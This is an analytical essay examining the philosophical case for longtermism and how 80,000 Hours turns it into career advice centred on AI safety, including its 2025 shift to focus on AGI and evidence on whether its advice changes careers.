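In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks the more general question of how long any difference we make will last. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes "exogenous nullifying events", which are later events that cancel the difference. If B saves humanity this century and a supervolcano kills everyone in the next, most of B's benefit disappears. The benefit would also be smaller if another intelligent species would eventually have replaced us had we died out.

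Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on preventing extinction. He cautiously assumes that the second option lowers the probability of extinction by two in 100 trillion. In the model where humanity settles space, preventing extinction has the higher expected value if events that would nullify this benefit have less than about a 0.0135% chance of happening each year, or 1.3% per century. But Tarsney calls his results mixed, because on some plausible assumptions its expected value is higher only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

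### Cluelessness and unawareness

So far the example has treated B's effect on extinction risk as known. Cluelessness is the worry that nobody has any real basis for such estimates. Hilary Greaves illustrates it with a barista who gives you a dollar too little in change. As 80,000 Hours retells the case, if you push back to the counter, you slightly delay everyone in the queue. The delays spread until they affect when somebody conceives a child, and eventually almost everyone in future generations is a different person. Greaves and MacAskill think this case is harmless because the possible good and bad effects cancel out, since you have no more reason to expect one than the other.

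You may have reasons to expect both good and bad effects from a large project, and no obvious way to weigh them. 80,000 Hours replies, following Greaves, that this is a bigger problem for work like Programme A. Saving 1,000 people alters families, economies and politics for centuries in ways nobody can foresee. If you deflect an asteroid that would have killed everyone, you know the most important long-run effect, which is that humanity continues.

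Even work on asteroids could raise the risk of extinction. *High risk, low reward* notes that Ord and others oppose research into deflecting them, because people could use the technology to steer one towards Earth. Suppose B is a similar gamble, with a 51% chance of lowering extinction risk by 50 in 100 million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The net effect is a cut of one in 100 million. If the two probabilities were swapped, with a trillion future lives at stake, B would lead to an expected loss of 10,080 lives. Each probability would have changed by only two percentage points, and nobody can estimate the effects of AI policy that precisely.

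Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right for some technical research, but less obvious for work that also speeds up AI or intensifies competition between countries. They admit the probabilities are contentious and list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

Unawareness, which Anthony DiGiovanni took up again in 2025, is a deeper problem because it concerns possibilities you haven't thought of at all. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without thinking to help bring about the scientific revolution. Their solution is to add a catch-all category to the calculation, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". But the donor still has to decide whether those possibilities make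 B look better or worse, and by definition has nothing to go on. Treating them as cancelling out is a further assumption, and the medieval example gives some reason to doubt it.

### Betting on tiny probabilities

Even if the estimate for B is exactly right, there is a 99.999999% chance that B makes no difference to whether humanity survives, in which case the donor will have let 1,000 people die for nothing. Greaves and MacAskill describe a starker choice, between saving 1,000 lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives in expectation, yet many people would feel free to refuse it. The worry about favoring such gambles is called fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill consider it one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

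Refusing such gambles also has a difficult consequence. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of bets, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the last and a much bigger prize. If you prefer a sure thing to the final bet, and your preferences are consistent, then somewhere in the series you must turn down an arbitrarily larger prize because of a tiny drop in probability.

80,000 Hours compares longtermist work with wearing a seat belt, which is very unlikely to save you on any one journey, and argues that a large group can achieve what no single member could. A thousand programmes like B would together cut extinction risk by one in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill think it isn't fanatical for a society to act on such odds, since cyclists wear helmets against risks of one in a million. They are less sure about an individual donor, whose $10,000 might change the odds by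 one in ten billion. The comparison with a group helps only if the other programmes exist and their effects add up. 80,000 Hours says it would look much more seriously at other priorities if the chance of reducing the risks were negligible.

### What "over the long term" does and doesn't imply

Longtermism has weaker and stronger versions. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it as the view that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong version. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future (roughly, everything more than 100 years away), and does much more good there than in the near future.

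The phrase "over the long term" implies only that long-run effects count. In the last row of the table, the donor counts every life in every later century, exactly as the working definition requires, and still picks Programme A. To reach strong longtermism you need to add several claims:

- The expected number of future lives is vast, even allowing for later risks.
- Some available action predictably improves the far future, and the improvement lasts.
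- Wellbeing doesn't matter less because it comes later.
- It is reasonable to act on small probabilities of very large benefits.

Working impartially already gives 80,000 Hours most of the third claim. The others are mainly about facts and about decision-making under uncertainty.

The result of Greaves and MacAskill's comparison depends heavily on its inputs. They estimate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. On their most conservative estimate of the future, 100 trillion lives, the same amount saves 0.00003 lives if spent on detecting asteroids and 0.02 if spent on preparing for pandemics, both fewer than nets. Only AI safety does better than nets, at 100 lives, and they admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for that figure. Keeping their AI estimate but assuming a permanent one-in-six extinction risk, as in the example, reduces the 100 lives to about 0.06. That is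 still more than twice as many as nets save, but the lead is too small to trust when the inputs are educated guesses.

Even if strong longtermism is right about which outcomes are best, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to bring them about. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this a logical gap. Greaves and MacAskill try to close it by arguing that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small, and no serious constraint applies. 80,000 Hours makes no strong claims about obligation, so it doesn't need this argument.

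80,000 Hours may not need the most sweeping form of strong longtermism either. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) argue that the standard case supports only a "minimal" version, on which philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct far more resources to risks from technology. This version is compatible with the far future being irrelevant to most everyday decisions, and with society spending less than 2% of world GDP on those risks. Because it covers career choice, the minimal version is enough for most of 80,000 Hours' advice.

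80,000 Hours sometimes makes stronger claims. In its article on longtermism, it calls improving the prospects of future generations "a top moral priority". In its article on social impact, it goes further and says that because there could be so many future people, "the main focus" of efforts to do good should be to leave them the best possible world. That conclusion depends on the extra claims about risk, persistence and probability, none of which is in the definition.

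## How the definition leads to careers in AI safety

The working definition doesn't mention AI or any other problem. To get from the definition to a job, 80,000 Hours first compares problems by how much good an extra person could do on each, then compares the careers in which someone could work on them.

### Comparing problems

It is hard to estimate directly how much good an extra person would do, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the estimate into three factors:

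- *Scale*: how much better would the world be if we solved the problem?
- *Solvability*: if we doubled the resources going to it, what share of the problem would we solve?
- *Neglectedness*: how many people or dollars already go to it? (Fewer is better.)

Each factor is a ratio, and the units cancel when you multiply them:

> good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

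Todd supplies most of the numbers for AI in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of the 2026 career guide. He treats a 10% chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the future's potential) as equivalent to about 800 million deaths. He also finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could lower the risk by one percentage point. (He writes "by 1%", but his arithmetic needs a full point.) 80,000 Hours puts the number of people now working on AI risks at under 10,000. If we round that up, another 10,000 would double the effort and remove a tenth of the risk:

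| Factor | Assumption | In the formula's units |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Ending the risk saves 800 million expected lives | 8 million lives per 1% of the problem |
| Solvability | Doubling the effort removes a tenth of the risk | 0.1% of the problem per 1% more effort |
| Neglectedness | 10,000 people work on it already | 0.01% more effort per extra person |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 8,000 lives per extra person. If a million people already worked on the problem and everything else stayed the same, the result would be 80.

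The result is easy to inflate by accident. Todd writes in his chapter that only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, meaning research into making AI systems act as intended and limiting the damage if they don't. Combining that figure with the scale of *all* AI risks would give an answer ten times too high. 80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem, and that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones.

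The definition affects the formula through scale. In the framework's scoring table, cutting extinction risk by 1% counts the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. Measurement can't establish that equivalence, because it depends on how much future people matter and how many there will be. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, says the table isn't fully up to date, and invites readers with other values to define scale differently. 80,000 Hours itself judges scale by what matters most for future generations.

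### Comparing careers

The 2022 guide compares careers on four factors, starting with the problem you work on. The others are how effective your solution is, how much leverage you have (the money, attention or skill you can direct towards it) and how well the work fits you. For example, Sophie Rose, a reader whom 80,000 Hours advised, was training to be a doctor in Australia. She switched to a more neglected problem, pandemics, and to a promising solution, trials that deliberately infect volunteers so that vaccines can be tested faster. She then gained leverage by cofounding a nonprofit that signed up 30,000 volunteers.

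The four factors multiply, so a path that is twice as good on each has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times the impact. A path that scores near zero on any factor has almost no impact, even if the problem is pressing.

Errors multiply too. If you rate a career twice as high as you should on all four factors, you overrate its impact sixteenfold. The option that looks best out of many is also likely to be one you have overrated. 80,000 Hours' *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact*, a later version that merges solution and leverage into one factor, makes some allowance for such errors. Being ten times better on each of three factors would multiply impact by 1,000, but 80,000 Hours notes that people can rarely improve on every factor at once. It concludes that you can often find a path 10 times better than your current plan, and sometimes one over 100 times better.

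### Which steps are moral and which are empirical

The definition covers the moral questions in the case for AI safety careers: whose wellbeing counts, whether future people count as much as present ones, and whether to act on expected value when success is unlikely. None of these questions is about AI, so the case also needs at least three empirical claims.

*AGI may come soon.* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Todd's chapter reports that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, has fallen from 50 years away to five since 2020. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

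*The risk is large.* The median researcher in that survey gave about a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on deep learning, puts the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10–20%. Todd thinks 5% is too low. These are judgements by informed people, but nobody has a track record of predicting events like this.

*Few people work on it, and more would help.* The headcount is the most reliable of these numbers. There is the least support for the claim that more people would help, and Todd grants that progress is much harder to recognize on AI risk than on global health or factory farming.

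80,000 Hours says that if it rejected its views on AGI, existential risk, future generations and uncertain bets, AI would stand out less in its ranking, and factory farming and global health would move up. If it also stopped counting non-humans, global health might come first.

### The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but for years it kept researching many others. In March 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the transition to AGI go well, and do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons: AGI could arrive much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier, there is a window for influencing it before laws and norms settle, and 80,000 Hours is well placed to help people use that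 window. 80,000 Hours also lacked the staff to cover AI well alongside everything else.

80,000 Hours says its decision to specialise in AI is likely right even through its "cause-impartial lens", which means choosing between causes only by how much good it can do. It says its values haven't changed, which seems fair, since someone with the same values who expected AGI in 2100 would have had much less reason to specialise. But impartiality between causes isn't by itself a reason to drop most of them. An adviser could rank AI first and still do more good by serving readers who will never work on it, particularly if few others advise them. 80,000 Hours accepts that the neglected areas will become more neglected, and calls the decision a bet.

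In the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement, a reader named Rocky argued that newer projects couldn't soon replace 80,000 Hours as a trusted adviser with a thirteen-year record. Rocky would have preferred a separate organisation for AGI, and added that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear and biological risks doing their best work now, whether or not they believe in the timeline. A staff member replied that a separate website remained possible, but that the existing one didn't convey the urgency the team felt. Work on nuclear and biological risks would stay in scope where it helped AI go well, and the old articles would stay online.

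Others objected to the process. *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a self-described newcomer, said the change might be justified but was wary of the "lack of transparency and input". Another critic saw the change as part of a trend away from asking which causes matter most. Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, replied that she also wanted more research on that question, and that it was hard to stay open to changing course while pursuing one course with enough focus to succeed.

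A commenter called untanglerfish asked for a public commitment to return to the broader approach if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it was planning to identify warning signs, but it named none in its announcement. The request looks more reasonable now that 80,000 Hours has changed its timeline without changing its strategy. Until January 2026, it described AGI as plausible "by 2030". It now says "within the next decade", because it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. A delay of a few years probably shouldn't reverse the strategy, but without a stated condition, outsiders can't tell how long a delay would have to be to reverse it.

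When asked about animals, chief of staff Binksmith said 80,000 Hours plans to keep non-human sentient beings in its definition of impact. But it is no longer looking for new ways to help animals that don't involve AI.

### The advice in late 2026

Soon after changing its strategy, 80,000 Hours updated its problem list (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It added the use of AI to seize power, ranking it near the top, and removed "meta" problems, such as building effective altruism and researching global priorities. It still considers the meta problems important, but found them hard to rank against the problems they are supposed to help solve.

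The 2026 guide ranks three problems highest, and nearly equally: losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. In September 2026, the menu of 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed these first, followed by great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. The menu's "emerging priorities" were the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment (people losing influence step by step as AI takes over economic and political roles), s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), AI-enhanced decision making, space governance and catastrophic misuse of AI.

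The same menu had nine AI-focused career paths: governance and policy, technical safety research, building the AI safety field, security, hardware, China-related work, macrostrategy research (studying the biggest questions about humanity's future), advocacy, and grantmaking. The "other top paths" included journalism, pandemic prevention, and earning to give.

80,000 Hours doesn't tell everyone to take one of the nine, because personal fit can outweigh the choice of problem. A brilliant opportunity in global health may beat a mediocre one in AI, and a great economist should usually look for a way to apply economics to a pressing problem instead of retraining as a biologist.

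### Does the case need longtermism?

In the earlier example, Programme B saved 80 expected lives among people now alive, against Programme A's 1,000. If B cut extinction risk by one in a million instead of one in 100 million, it would save 8,000 expected lives, eight times as many as A, without counting anyone not yet born. Todd's estimate implies that each of his 10,000 workers would also cut the risk by one in a million. He reckons that 8,000 lives is perhaps 20 times as many as someone could save over a career of earning to give for global health, which implies that such a career would save about 400.

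The blogger Scott Alexander and the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have also argued that the danger to people alive today can justify a great deal of work on existential risk. Neel Nanda, whom 80,000 Hours advised as an undergraduate, was sceptical of longtermism but came to think AGI posed a real risk to people today. He now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models.

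The argument works if the inputs are right, but Todd's factor of 20 depends on his 10,000 people reducing the risk by a full percentage point. If they instead remove 1% *of* the risk, and the risk is 10%, each of them saves 800 lives, only twice as many as the donor. If the risk is 5%, each saves 400, the same as the donor. Longtermism would then favour the AI career, unless later risks made the future short.

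A second difficulty is that the argument from present lives supports work on extinction risks, including engineered pandemics, better than it supports work on concentration of power. Todd says an existential catastrophe is at least as bad as everyone alive today dying. That is true of extinction, but if a dictator used AI to take permanent control and most people survived, the loss would fall largely on later generations. Someone who counted only people now alive couldn't treat that loss as equal to eight billion deaths.

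In 2023, 80,000 Hours said that effects on future generations were the main reason for its focus on existential risk. It now says that AI and biological risks would "plausibly" still come top without concern for future generations or non-humans, provided AGI is transformative and could arrive as soon as 2030. Both statements can be true, because a choice can be justified even without its main reason. But the second sets aside animals along with future people, so it doesn't cover a reader who cares about present animals but not about future generations. For that reader, the main alternative to AI is factory farming, which Todd says attracts only about $400 million a year in philanthropic funding. Whether AI still ranks higher depends on how much weight chickens get, which the definition leaves open.

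### Does the advice change careers?

80,000 Hours clearly reaches the people it is aimed at. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 cites the 2024 EA Survey, in which 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% mentioned 80,000 Hours, second only to personal connections. The survey relies on people's recollections and samples effective altruists, so it misses readers who took the advice without joining the movement and those who rejected both. It also doesn't show how many respondents would have ended up in the same jobs anyway.

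Counts of actual jobs are more informative:

- *Job board.* 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through its job board in 2024. The count includes grants and volunteer projects.
- *Employers' reports.* 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* describes a later survey of 91 organisations, through which it learned of about 181 more placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of top candidates.
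- *Headhunting.* From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches for employers and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches.

80,000 Hours thinks the job board figures are too low, perhaps by a factor of three, because many people never report back. But the figures could equally be too high as measures of impact, because a person who found a job on the board might have found it elsewhere, or been hired over another applicant who was nearly as good.

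The headhunting count is meant to address the first problem. In 15 cases in 2025, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied another way. 80,000 Hours says these roles "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled", but the evidence doesn't support that strong a claim, since the employer might have hired another candidate. Headhunting also has limited reach. *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles* reports that about half the people hired for roles 80,000 Hours searched for were never in its database.

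80,000 Hours sometimes acts on disappointing results. It spent $4.8 million on paid marketing over two and a half years, then cut back when an internal analysis suggested that the adverts weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough. But none of these numbers measures whether the people who moved into AI safety have reduced the risk, and the figure of 8,000 lives depends on that reduction.

### Working at AI companies

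Some of the most influential safety jobs are at the companies building the most powerful AI. The 2026 guide presents Nanda's move to Google DeepMind as a success. It also says that the leading companies are in a race that tempts them to cut corners on safety, and that they are explicitly trying to build superintelligence.

80,000 Hours' guide *Which careers help the most people?* advises against taking a job that seems morally wrong, "even if the benefits appear to outweigh the harms". Todd considers the hard case of Oskar Schindler, who ran a munitions factory for the Nazis and used his earnings to save hundreds of Jews. He tells readers that they are probably not Schindler. He also limits earning to give to jobs whose direct effects are neutral or slightly good, such as engineering for Google Maps. Given 80,000 Hours' view of AI's risks, an engineer who makes frontier models more capable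 and donates half their salary seems unlikely to qualify.

The impact of a safety researcher at the same company is harder to assess. 80,000 Hours names AI companies as places where people can do a lot of accidental harm, and says that working there is good only for those who stay firmly focused on having a positive impact. Good intentions may not be enough, because safety research can make a model less dangerous but can also make it easier to sell, or reassure regulators who ought to be worried. If a researcher has a 60% chance of cutting extinction risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, the expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 1,600, and at even odds it falls to zero.

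In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the two most-cited AI researchers, published a call for people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. Whether an impact estimate supports that advice depends on what a researcher would achieve inside, who would replace them and what they would do instead. Under 80,000 Hours' constraint, however, a researcher should leave if helping such a company seems very wrong, even if staying would save more lives.

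Common sense doesn't settle whether to work at an AI company, because the industry is new and people disagree sharply about it. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't settle it either. If AI is more dangerous, a good safety researcher might save more lives from inside a company, but helping that company build AI also seems worse. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% therefore has stronger reasons both to take the job and to refuse it than someone who puts it at 1%.
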